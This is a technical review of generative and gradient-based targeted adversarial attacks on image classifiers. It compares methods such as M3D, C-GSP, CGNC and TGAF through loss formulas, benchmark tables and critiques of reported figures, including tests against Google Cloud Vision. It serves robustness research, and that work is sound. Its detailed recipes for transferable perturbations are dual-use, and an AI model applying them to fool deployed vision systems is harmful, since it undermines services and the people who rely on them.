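During training, TTAA also deletes random squares of the perturbation before adding it to the image. This trains the generator to spread the pattern out, because a pattern concentrated entirely in one corner would fail whenever that corner was deleted.

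Wang and colleagues tested only three targets (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), on 10,000 images. Their best-known result is a 95.13% success rate from a VGG-19 surrogate to DenseNet-121, compared with 41.24% for TTP. The table's success rates are averages over six unseen victims, and the source images in its last two columns are paintings. DRA is a per-image attack that uses the distribution of natural images as well as the surrogate's gradient.

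| Surrogate | DRA | TTP | TTAA | TTP, paintings | TTAA, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.5 | 36.9 | 76.0 | 36.7 | 42.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 82.1 | 58.1 | 68.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 | 52.7 | 61.5 |

TTAA beats TTP in every comparison of averages, but its 39-point lead with VGG-19 shrinks to six when the source images are paintings. From VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, its success rate falls from 95.13% to 39.12%, below TTP's 42.54%. TTAA's strongest result therefore depends on having source photographs like the victim's. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) criticizes generative targeted attacks more broadly for needing a great deal of training data from the victim's own domain. The evidence for TTP is mixed. Paintings lower its success rate by about two points at most in the TTP paper's tests, but by up to ten in those of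 Wang and colleagues.

The table is also evidence that per-image attacks can produce a chosen class. DRA, a per-image attack, beats TTP on all three surrogates. It also slightly beats TTAA on VGG-19, mainly because TTAA does badly against SqueezeNet.

Wang and colleagues report that TTAA loses only about three points against adversarially trained victims, but those victims were probably easy to fool. In their tests, TTP reached 45.7% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whereas Naseer and colleagues had measured at most 4.63% against versions of that network trained to resist small L∞ perturbations.

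In the ablation, the KL loss alone gave the lowest success rate on each of three surrogate–victim pairs. Adding the feature discriminator raised the rate considerably, and deleting squares raised it further.

### M3D trains two surrogates to disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, take a different route to the same goal. Their method, M3D, uses an ordinary class label and no target photographs. What it changes is the surrogate. There are two of them, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and both keep learning while the generator trains. Three losses are involved:

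$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathrm{CE}(f_1(x^{adv}), t) + \mathrm{CE}(f_2(x^{adv}), t)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_d = \|f_1(x^{adv}) - f_2(x^{adv})\|_1$$
$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathrm{CE}(f_1(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_2(x), y)$$

$\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how far both surrogates are from predicting the target class $t$, $\mathcal{L}_d$ measures how much their predictions for the perturbed image differ, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how badly they classify clean images. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_a + \mathcal{L}_d$. The surrogates then minimise $\mathcal{L}_c - \mathcal{L}_d$, which keeps them accurate on clean images while making their predictions on perturbed images differ as much as possible. If a perturbed image sits near the edge of the target region, the surrogates can easily shift their boundaries so that one of them no longer predicts the target, so the generator can best lower its loss by moving the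 image further into that region.

Zhao and colleagues derive this procedure from an upper bound on the attack's error against the victim:

$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, t) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s, t) \;+\; \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h, h') \;+\; \Omega$$

The left side is the attack's error on the victim $h_b$. The right side is the sum of the attack's measured error on a surrogate $h_s$, the largest measured disagreement between any two classifiers in a set $\mathcal{H}$, and a statistical correction $\Omega$ for measuring on a finite sample. The core of the proof is the triangle inequality. If the surrogate predicts the target class on 98% of perturbed images, and no two classifiers in the set disagree on more than 10% of them, then the victim must predict the target class on at least 88%, apart from the correction.

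The bound has demanding assumptions:

- The victim has to belong to $\mathcal{H}$, which Zhao and colleagues define as the classifiers that perform well on the task. Two such classifiers could agree on every clean photograph and still disagree on every perturbed one, in which case the bound allows the attack to fail completely.
- M3D can't search the whole of $\mathcal{H}$. Both surrogates are copies of one pretrained network, one of them fine-tuned for a few steps so that they start out slightly different. Their disagreement may say little about a victim with another architecture.
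- The proof, which Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023) give in *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, writes $\Omega$ out in full. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the part that depends only on sample size is about 0.012. The rest depends on how easily the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ could fit random labels, and for large neural networks that could be substantial. Zhao and colleagues treat it as minor without estimating it.

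So the bound motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that the attack will transfer. The experiments are better evidence for M3D. On the ten-target test, it averaged 74.6% with VGG-19 as the surrogate architecture, 91.9% with DenseNet-121 and 93.6% with ResNet-50, which is 37, 32 and 14 points above TTP. M3D trains on two networks and TTP on one, but even with four networks, TTP averaged only 60.5% for VGG and 82.8% for DenseNet. Only TTP's ResNet ensemble came close to M3D.

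The ablation separates the effect of a second surrogate from the effect of the disagreement. All the methods below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate architecture. The figures for GAP, CDA and TTP come from Naseer and colleagues.

| Method | Average over four ordinary victims | ResNet-50 trained on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 64.2 | 13.0 |
| CDA | 69.4 | 9.2 |
| TTP | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| M3D with one frozen surrogate | 77.6 | 24.2 |
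| M3D with two trainable surrogates, no $\mathcal{L}_d$ | 80.4 | 31.5 |
| Full M3D | 93.6 | 65.4 |

Adding a second surrogate raises the success rate by about three percentage points on ordinary victims, and making the two surrogates disagree raises it by another 13. Against the victim trained on repainted images, making them disagree more than doubles the success rate.

M3D's version with one frozen surrogate trains on plain cross-entropy with the target label, as targeted CDA in effect does, but it also uses TTP's blur and augmentations. On ordinary victims, it beats CDA by eight points and comes within about two points of TTP. Much of TTP's advantage over CDA on these victims may therefore come from the blur and augmentations, while its comparison to real photographs may matter more on harder victims. This is only a rough estimate because the training settings differ between the two papers.

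Zhao and colleagues also compared how often TTP and M3D moved an image out of its original class, and found little difference. M3D does better at targeted attacks because more of the images that leave their original class end up in the chosen one, which is the part of targeted transfer that Liu and colleagues had found difficult.

They then tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns its ten most likely labels for an image. They submitted 100 examples from each method for each of five targets, and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten labels meant roughly the same as the target. M3D's success rate averaged 38.4% and TTP's 11.8%. This criterion is lenient, particularly for "French bulldog", where the label "dog" was enough. ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, so some of the images would have received that label without any attack.

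TTP, TTAA and M3D need a separate generator for each target class and each surrogate. Zhao and colleagues call this M3D's main limitation, since an attacker who wanted to be able to target any ImageNet class would have to train 1,000 generators. They suggest using a single generator that takes the target class as an input.

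## Can one generator serve many target classes, as C-GSP proposes?

Instead of training 1,000 generators, one for each ImageNet class, an attacker can train a single generator for all of them. MAN, a method from 2019, did this, but covering so many classes made it hard for the attack to transfer. C-GSP, a method by Yang and colleagues, uses 20 generators that each cover 50 classes and take the target class as a second input.

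### How the class enters the generator

C-GSP represents the target class as a one-hot vector, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the class's position and 0 everywhere else. A small mapping network turns this list into a shorter vector $w$. The generator's first layers shrink the clean image to a coarse grid of features. The generator then copies $w$ to every position on the grid and appends it to the image's features as extra channels. The remaining layers turn the combined grid into a perturbation.

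Because $w$ is the same at every position, it contains no information about shape or layout. It also starts with no information about the class's appearance. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix picks out one column of the matrix, so each class begins as an arbitrary code. The generator can learn what a viaduct looks like only from the surrogate's gradients.

Each training step pairs a batch of images with randomly chosen target classes $c$ and minimises

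$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + \epsilon \cdot \tanh(G_\theta(x, w_c))),\; c\big)\Big]$$

The loss is plain cross-entropy with the target label, so C-GSP, unlike TTP, needs no photographs of the target class. C-GSP also blurs the perturbation during training, which lets the generator adapt to the blur and seems to matter a lot. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, C-GSP averaged 36.4% success against three adversarially trained victims, compared with 5.1% for a version of CDA that blurs the perturbation only after training.

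Yang and colleagues first tested C-GSP with eight target classes on the 1,000 competition images, at a budget of 16. One C-GSP generator trained on Inception-v3 averaged 51.1% over six ordinary convolutional victims, while eight CDA generators averaged 45.1% and eight TTP generators 46.0%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged 47.0% and CDA 40.7%. So a shared generator can match dedicated ones, although C-GSP's tanh projection and blur also differ from CDA's and may account for its lead.

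### Splitting 1,000 classes among 20 generators

As one generator covers more classes, its success rate changes little at first and then declines, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a single network. With eight classes, C-GSP averaged 51.1% over the six victims. In the paper's second test, which follows the rules of the 2017 competition and draws targets from all 1,000 classes, it averaged 29.1% over the same victims, with the same surrogate and budget.

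Some of that drop probably comes from harder targets. SI-DIM, a gradient-optimisation attack that adds scaled copies of the image to DIM, also fell, from an average of 3.5% to 2.5%, even though it searches separately for every image and so shares nothing between classes. Its 2.5% was still the best result of any gradient attack in the competition test. Some of the others took only 10 or 20 steps per image, compared with the 300 that Wang and colleagues allow in their benchmark, but the Logit attack took 300 and averaged only 2.0%.

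Yang and colleagues found that a generator trained on similar classes reached a worse loss and transferred less well than one trained on dissimilar classes. They describe this as mutual influence between the classes. One plausible reason is that similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, need almost the same perturbation, and a single network may struggle to learn the small differences.

To measure similarity, they used the surrogate's last layer, which has one weight vector for each class. A kernel function converts the distance between two of these vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1. They then drew groups with a k-determinantal point process (k-DPP), which selects a group $S$ of $k$ classes with probability

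$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

where $L_S$ is the table of similarities between the classes in $S$. For two classes with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. This is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be drawn. In a larger group, two nearly identical classes give the table two nearly identical rows, which brings the determinant close to zero.

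Repeating the draw on the remaining classes gives the 20 groups. Each draw leaves fewer classes for the next, and the last group is whatever remains, so the groups can't all be equally diverse.

Yang and colleagues also tested C-GSP on face recognition, where the target is a person. Against four unseen models, the average success rate was 64.3% with one target person and 57.9% with five. DIM's average fell by nearly as much, from 32.9% to 27.2%, so the five-person test was probably harder. Sharing one generator among a handful of targets therefore seems to reduce its success rate very little.

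### CGNC replaces the label with text

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, objected that a one-hot label does not describe the class to the generator. Their method, CGNC, puts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a {class}" and passes it through CLIP's text encoder, which produces similar 512-number vectors for similar classes.

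In CGNC, a small network compresses this vector to 16 numbers, which the generator adds as extra channels at several depths while it shrinks the image. The full vector enters the second half of the generator through two cross-attention layers. Cross-attention normally lets each position in an image draw on different parts of a text, but CLIP supplies only one vector for the whole phrase. If each image attends only to its own phrase, that vector always gets a weight of 1, so every position receives the same information. The text describes the class better than a one-hot label does, but it gives the generator no information about where to place features in the image.

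CGNC uses the same cross-entropy loss as C-GSP. On the eight-class test, it averaged 52.8% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 58.4% with ResNet-152. Fang and colleagues report leads over C-GSP of 10.1 and 17.9 points. Most of their C-GSP figures match those Yang and colleagues published, but the figures for two victim models are far lower. For Inception-ResNet-v2, they give 36.7%, where Yang and colleagues reported 66.6%. Against Yang and colleagues' averages, CGNC leads by only 1.7 and 11.4 points. That comparison is also imperfect, because Yang and colleagues tested C-GSP on DenseNet-201, while Fang and colleagues tested CGNC on DenseNet-121.

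A second test avoids this problem, because Fang and colleagues appear to have run both attacks themselves on the full ImageNet validation set. CGNC led by 9.8 points with Inception-v3 and 19.7 with ResNet-152.

It's less clear that the improvement comes from the text. The table combines their ablations with C-GSP's published results. All the generators used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and the success rates are averages over four unseen victim models (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201).

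| Generator | Class input | Cross-attention | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | one-hot | no | 47.4 |
| CGNC variant | one-hot | no | 57.4 |
| CGNC variant | one-hot | yes | 54.7 |
| CGNC variant | text | no | 59.2 |
| Full CGNC | text | yes | 65.4 |

With one-hot labels and no cross-attention, CGNC beats C-GSP by ten points, more than half of its total lead. CGNC adds the class at several depths, also trains on augmented copies of the images, and uses a learning rate ten times higher than C-GSP's, any of which could explain this gain. Replacing the one-hot labels with text adds less than two points. Text and cross-attention together add eight, although cross-attention makes the generator worse with one-hot labels.

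CGNC holds up better than C-GSP as classes are added. With 200 classes on one generator and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it led C-GSP by 14.7 points. With Inception-v3, Fang and colleagues estimate that five CGNC generators of 200 classes each would do about as well as 20 C-GSP generators of 50.

### AIM uses a photograph as the guide

Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, give the generator a photograph of the target class along with the clean image. At several layers, a small module resizes this guide image to match the generator's feature grid, and convolutions compute a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$ from it. The module then changes the generator's features $h$ to

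$$h' = (1 + \alpha)\,h + \beta$$

Unlike C-GSP's vector, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary from position to position, so the guide image can influence where the generator puts each feature.

AIM also changes the loss, which has two parts. The first pulls the surrogate's logits for the perturbed image towards those for the guide image and pushes them at least a small distance away from those for the clean image. The second does much the same with the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average success rate, including on the surrogate itself, was 16.5% with the logit part alone, 42.1% with the middle-layer part alone and 61.5% with both.

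The test covered the same three target classes as TTAA's, at a budget of 16. Over nine unseen victim models, three of them transformers, AIM averaged 57.5% with a ResNet-152 surrogate, compared with 36.5% for TTP. With DenseNet-169, the figures were 57.2% and 34.3%. Li and colleagues did not compare AIM with C-GSP, and their three classes differ from C-GSP's eight, so its gain over C-GSP is unknown. They also didn't test their losses without the guide image, so it is unclear how much of the lead over TTP comes from the guide.

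The choice of guide image matters. For the great grey owl, random guide images averaged 57.2%, and the better of two hand-picked ones gave 65.1%. Selecting the guide by its CLIP score gave about 51%, which was worse than choosing at random.

In principle, a guide image could let one generator target a class it wasn't trained on, which a one-hot label can't do. Li and colleagues haven't shown this, because they trained generators for the three classes they tested.

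### TGAF gives the label a layout

In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) first looked for weaknesses in the perturbations from C-GSP and CGNC. These perturbations contain visible fragments of the target class, and Liu and colleagues argue that transfer depends on how complete the fragments are (quality) and how much of the image they fill (quantity).

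They illustrate both with a photograph of a trench coat. After they covered the buttons, a ResNet-152 gave "lab coat" a probability of 80%. When they added sea lion features instead, the probability of "sea lion" reached 87%, and adding more raised it to 99%. Different classifiers rely on different parts of an object, so a missing detail might not affect the surrogate's prediction but could make the attack fail on a victim that relies on that detail.

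By this standard, C-GSP and CGNC do poorly. For the target "barometer", their perturbations lack the pointer and scale markings. For "fig", the pattern is mostly at the edges of the image. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the one-dimensional label, which has no spatial structure, and suggest that the generator resorts to whichever features most easily make the surrogate predict the target class.

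TGAF gives each class a two-dimensional code, a 64-by-64 grid with four channels. Before training, the attacker computes this grid once per class by giving the class name and a short description to Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, and saves the result. The generator resizes the grid, combines it with the image's features, and then applies cross-attention, which now has many different positions to attend to.

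To spread the features out, TGAF also deletes parts of the perturbation during training, as TTAA does. At each step it divides the perturbation into nine blocks of random sizes and deletes two of them.

On the eight-class test, TGAF averaged 68.9% over the six convolutional victims with an Inception-v3 surrogate and 64.3% with ResNet-152. These averages are 17.8 and 17.3 points above C-GSP's published ones, and 16.1 and 5.9 points above CGNC's. C-GSP leads narrowly on Inception-ResNet-v2, but only if its published figures are used, and these are in question because Fang and colleagues reported much lower ones.

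The ablations support only part of the diagnosis. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two-dimensional code with CLIP's text vector, the average fell by 6.3 points with Inception-v3 and 4.3 with ResNet-152. The two-dimensional layout helps, but with Inception-v3 it explains well under half of the lead over CGNC. Masking by deleting blocks matters at least as much. Switching to CGNC's masking method lowered the average by 9.2 points with Inception-v3, and removing masking lowered it by 4.3 with ResNet-152.

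Liu and colleagues also measured feature quality directly, by comparing a perturbation's features with the average features of real photographs of the class. TGAF's similarity score was 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two older methods, which is a modest difference for a method designed to improve feature quality.

### Coverage against strength

An attacker who cares about only one class can fine-tune a multi-target generator on that class. Fang and colleagues did this with CGNC, fixing the text and training for five more passes through ImageNet. Simple fine-tuning raised the average success rate from 52.8% to 60.5% with Inception-v3 and from 58.4% to 62.4% with ResNet-152, but lowered the rate for some classes. Deleting random patches of the perturbation during fine-tuning raised the averages to 70.0% and 68.8%, though one of the eight classes still lost two points with Inception-v3.

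Some of this 17-point gain with Inception-v3 must come from extra training rather than from covering one class instead of eight. In ten passes with the target chosen at random from eight classes, each class gets about 1.25 passes' worth of images, while five passes on one class give it four times as many. The masking is also new at this stage and may contribute to the gain, since TGAF, which masks from the start, reaches 68.9% with one generator for all eight classes.

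*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds on the capacity explanation by replacing the small generator with a pretrained diffusion model. The model moves the clean image part of the way towards noise in six steps, and a fine-tuned copy that receives the target class brings it back in another six. Clipping then keeps the perturbation within the budget. An attack therefore takes 12 passes through a large network instead of one through a small one, though it still needs no gradients from the surrogate.

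The table gives average success rates on the eight-class test, over six unseen convolutional victims. C-GSP's figures are the published ones.

| Attack | Classes per generator | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 8 | 51.1 | 47.0 |
| CGNC | 8 | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| CGNC, fine-tuned | 1 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| TGAF | 8 | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| Dual-Flow | 8 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned | 1 | 76.8 | 73.2 |

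Fine-tuning adds only two or three points to Dual-Flow. (Chen and colleagues report an average of 76.1% for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 version, but their results for the six victims average 73.2%.) The small gain is consistent with a larger network having enough capacity for eight classes, but it is weak evidence because the fine-tuning was also much lighter than CGNC's. Dual-Flow was trained on about 50,000 images per class, then fine-tuned on 40,000 more.

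Training for a single class also can't make up for a poor surrogate. Yang and colleagues trained a version of C-GSP for the class "sea lion" at a budget of 10. It succeeded on 29.8% of images when transferred from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, but on 0.14% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152.

With good enough training, sharing a generator among eight classes reduces attack success only slightly. The TGAF and Dual-Flow results are all for eight classes, so they don't show whether these newer methods can cover ImageNet. Fang and colleagues went up to 200 classes per generator. C-GSP is the only one of these attacks with a result on all 1,000 classes, at 29.1%.

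## Do generators transfer better than gradient-optimised attacks?

Most comparisons so far come from papers introducing a generator, which often ran the per-image attacks for only 10 or 20 steps. Two later benchmarks ran both kinds of attack on shared sets of images. In untargeted attacks at a budget of 16, the best generators beat all but a few recent per-image attacks. At a budget of 8, most generators lose their lead. The strongest targeted attack in the newer benchmark is a per-image one.

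### Twenty-three attacks on 5,000 images

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared five generators with 18 per-image attacks. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that four convolutional classifiers all label correctly, so any changed label on those classifiers is an error. They also attacked a vision transformer, ViT-B, which mislabels 5.3% of the images before any attack.

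They set up the per-image attacks more carefully than most generator papers do. Momentum attacks ran for 10 steps and all the others for 50, because momentum attacks transferred worse with more steps. Attacks that transform the image averaged the gradient over five random copies at each step. The number of copies matters a lot. When DI attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, their success rate was 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20.

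The table gives success rates in per cent at a budget of 16, and the last column gives the average at a budget of 8. The five per-image attacks come first. PGD is the plain baseline. FIA disrupts the middle-layer features that matter most to the surrogate's prediction. IAA adjusts the surrogate's activation functions and shortcut connections to improve transfer. RFA uses a lightly adversarially trained surrogate.

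| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average | Average, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 54.3 | 36.3 |
| DI | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 62.8 |
| IAA | 99.5 | 99.2 | 83.9 | 50.2 | 83.2 | 64.8 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 61.8 | 86.2 | 63.1 |
| RFA | 99.1 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 63.1 | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| GAP | 82.1 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 34.8 | 67.4 | 34.2 |
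| BIA | 97.1 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 50.3 | 83.4 | 53.7 |
| TTP | 97.1 | 97.3 | 89.0 | 64.3 | 86.9 | 49.3 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 92.7 | 65.6 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 94.6 | 41.3 |

On DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, several attacks of both kinds are close to 100%, so those two columns can't separate them. The differences appear on Inception-v3 and ViT. There, CDA and GAPF are clearly ahead of the per-image attacks in the table, and TTP does about as well as the best of those. BIA keeps up with them on Inception-v3 but falls well behind FIA and RFA on ViT, and GAP does worse than DI on both. (TTP is a targeted attack, but this test counts any wrong label as a success.)

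The choice of surrogate confounds this comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues give ResNet-50 as the surrogate for the whole table, but their appendix lists ResNet-152 for four of the five generators. In GAPF's original experiments, changing the surrogate moved its average by more than 20 points, so a different surrogate could account for the six to eight points by which GAPF and CDA lead RFA here. There are no per-image results for ResNet-152, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

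The design also weakens the per-image attacks by using only the core technique of each, although attackers normally combine several, such as DI with momentum. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did add DI or momentum to attacks from other categories, and the ranking within each category stayed much the same. But they didn't compare these stronger combinations with the generators.

### The lead depends on the budget

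When the budget is halved to 8, GAPF keeps a lead of less than one point over IAA but falls eight points behind RFA. CDA drops from first place to well below DI, and GAP does slightly worse than plain PGD. For the generators as a group, these results contradict Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' statement that their findings on transferability still hold at this budget.

The same applies to their conclusion that generators with feature losses (GAPF and BIA) outperform those with output losses (GAP and CDA). BIA beats CDA on all four victims at a budget of 8 but loses to it on all four at 16.

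Part of the reason may be that a per-image attack reruns its search for each budget, while a generator keeps the same weights and only the clipping changes. All the generators were trained at a budget of 10. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained GAP generators at budgets from 4 to 32 and tested each at several budgets. At a test budget of 16, the success rate varied by about 25 points depending on the training budget. Training budgets between 8 and 16 worked best at every test budget, although one would expect a matching budget to do best. So, at least for GAP, training at 10 and testing at 8 is not an obvious handicap.

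CDA's collapse may also be specific to the generator tested. At a budget of 8, it averaged 49.7% over the three convolutional victims. When Nakka and Salzmann retrained CDA against ResNet-152, it averaged 84.9% over four unseen convolutional classifiers at a budget of 10. The difference in budget seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### A victim of unknown design

All the classifiers above were trained on ImageNet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, whose architecture and training data are not public. They sent it 100 images per attack and counted an attack as successful if the service's top label changed. Among the generators, GAPF succeeded on 94 images, BIA on 88, CDA on 86 and GAP on 80. IAA was the best per-image attack and succeeded on 79, while DI succeeded on 65 and PGD on 55.

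With samples this small, a difference of a few images could easily be chance, but GAPF's lead of 15 over IAA probably isn't. GAP's result is surprising because it did worse than DI on all four ImageNet victims. The service uses many more specific and overlapping labels than a person would need to describe a picture, so its top label may be easy to change without making the answer seriously wrong. TTP, the only targeted attack in the test, scored only 67.

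### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is newer and covers more than a hundred attacks. It uses the 1,000 competition images and a budget of 16. Its main score for each untargeted attack is an average over 13 classifiers. GAPF (which the benchmark calls LTP) scores 75.1% and CDA (which it calls CDTP) scores 69.6%, while MI-FGSM scores only 38.3%. GRA, which averages the gradient over several points near the current image at each step, scores 67.9%. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before the per-image search, reaches 86.4%.

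These averages mix three kinds of result. One of the 13 classifiers is ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate, so for most attacks that score doesn't measure transfer. Seven are ordinary classifiers that the attack hasn't seen, and five are defences. The next table shows the unseen ordinary classifiers separately. The convolutional column averages VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the transformer column averages ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

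| Attack | Kind | Benchmark average | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | per image | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| DI with momentum | per image | 49.6 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| GRA | per image | 67.9 | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| CDA | generator | 69.6 | 97.8 | 60.8 |
| GAPF | generator | 75.1 | 99.0 | 78.9 |
| L2T | per image | 76.4 | 93.3 | 79.6 |
| MEF | per image | 77.5 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| DRA | per image, refined surrogate | 86.4 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
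| OPS | per image | 91.2 | 98.7 | 94.8 |

Across the seven unseen ordinary classifiers, GAPF averages 87.5% and DRA 88.2%. DRA's lead therefore shrinks from 11 points in the headline figure to 0.7 points when the defences are excluded. GAPF also moves ahead of L2T and MEF, and only DRA and OPS still beat it.

OPS is the clearest evidence that generators don't always transfer best. It requires no training and accumulates gradients from many copies of the image, each altered by random transformations and small random perturbations. It scores within a third of a point of GAPF on the convolutional victims and beats it by 16 points on the transformers. L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and MEF, which searches for regions where the loss stays high all around the image, also do slightly better than GAPF on transformers.

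Using a generator doesn't guarantee good transfer either. The benchmark's other generation-based attacks average between 42.9% and 58.5%. GE-AdvGAN scores 52.2%, only a little more than DI with momentum.

The surrogates may differ here as well. An attack usually does best on its own surrogate, but GE-AdvGAN fools ResNet-50 on 68.1% of images and both VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 on about 90%, so its generator was probably trained against a network other than ResNet-50. DSVA's certainly was, because Wu and colleagues built that attack on self-supervised vision transformers. For CDA and GAPF, the scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are too close to tell whether ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

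However, the benchmark's limit of 10 steps may lower the success rates of some per-image attacks. FIA succeeded on 88.4% of images against Inception-v3 when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave it 50 steps, but on 40.2% in the benchmark. The benchmark is harder in general, since MI-FGSM took 10 steps in both studies and still fell from 55.8% to 37.4%, but FIA fell by more than twice as many points.

### CDA on a vision transformer

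The two studies' results differ most for CDA on ViT, where the success rate was 82.1% in the first and 38.3% in the second. Both used a budget of 16.

Something other than CDA causes some of the difference. Between the same two studies, MI-FGSM's success rate on ViT fell from 31.4% to 14.5% with the same number of steps, and GAPF's fell from 72.5% to 53.5%. The studies used different test images, and perhaps different trained weights for the same architectures. Wang and colleagues note that recent ResNet-family weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and recommend using them.

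But CDA fell by 44 points and GAPF by only 19, so the CDA generator probably also differed between the two studies. CDA has pretrained generators for four surrogates, and the studies may have used different ones. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests with ImageNet training images, CDA's average ranged from 58.5% to 91.4% depending on the surrogate.

CDA's success on ViT also depends heavily on the budget. In tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, it rose from 15.9% at a budget of 8 to 82.1% at 16, or about eight points per unit of budget. GAPF gained about six points per unit. Because success changes so quickly with budget, a slightly more robust ViT could lower it by tens of points.

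Results on ViT are a poor guide to transformers in general. In the 2026 benchmark, CDA succeeds on 38.3% of images against ViT, 44.6% against PiT, 68.7% against Swin and 91.6% against Visformer, which includes convolutional layers. GAPF beats CDA on all four, with rates from 53.5% to 98.4%, so the earlier study's result on ViT, where CDA led GAPF by almost ten points, looks like the exception.

### Did targeted gradient attacks take too few steps?

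In TTP's original comparison of targeted transfer, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, TTP averaged 79.7% and the per-image attack DIM averaged 12.4%. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that such comparisons stopped the per-image attacks too early. Untargeted attacks converge within a few steps, so researchers usually ran 20 steps or fewer. They kept that limit for targeted attacks, which take far longer to converge.

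They ran I-FGSM with momentum, DI and the translation-invariant blur for up to 300 steps. DI was essential, while momentum or the blur alone barely improved the poor targeted transfer. They suggest that DI works better than the blur because it draws a new random transformation at every step, while the blur stays fixed.

Zhao, Liu and Larson also replaced the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the target class's logit $a'_t$ has size $1 - p'_t$, where $p'_t$ is the surrogate's probability for that class, so the gradient shrinks to zero as $p'_t$ approaches 1. They argue that further steps then achieve little. Their Logit attack maximises $a'_t$ directly, so its gradient with respect to $a'_t$ always has size 1.

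The table gives targeted success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 4.1 |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |

The two losses look nearly equal on DenseNet-121 after 20 steps but are 30 points apart after 300. Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. With several surrogates, the Po+Trip loss scored higher than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6%) but lower after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%).

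The vanishing gradient can't be the whole explanation for the Logit attack's success, though. The attack moves each pixel according to the gradient's sign, and momentum first divides each gradient by its own size. A gradient that is a hundred times smaller gives the same step, unless it becomes too small for the computer to represent. The direction is a more likely reason. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the pixels is

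$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p'_t)\Big[\nabla_x a'_t - \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p'_i}{1-p'_t}\,\nabla_x a'_i\Big]$$

Normalising removes the factor in front. The rest raises the target's logit relative to those of the other classes to which the surrogate still assigns the most probability, whereas the Logit attack raises only the target's logit. The victim may assign the most probability to different classes, so lowering the logits of the surrogate's top classes could use up part of the perturbation on changes that don't transfer.

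### The Logit attack against TTP

A later version of *On Success and Simplicity* compares the Logit attack directly with TTP on TTP's ten target classes. It tests both a single surrogate, ResNet-50, and a group of four, ResNet-18, 50, 101 and 152. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

| Budget | Attack | One surrogate, DenseNet-121 | One surrogate, VGG-16 | Four surrogates, DenseNet-121 | Four surrogates, VGG-16 |
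|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9 | 72.5 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
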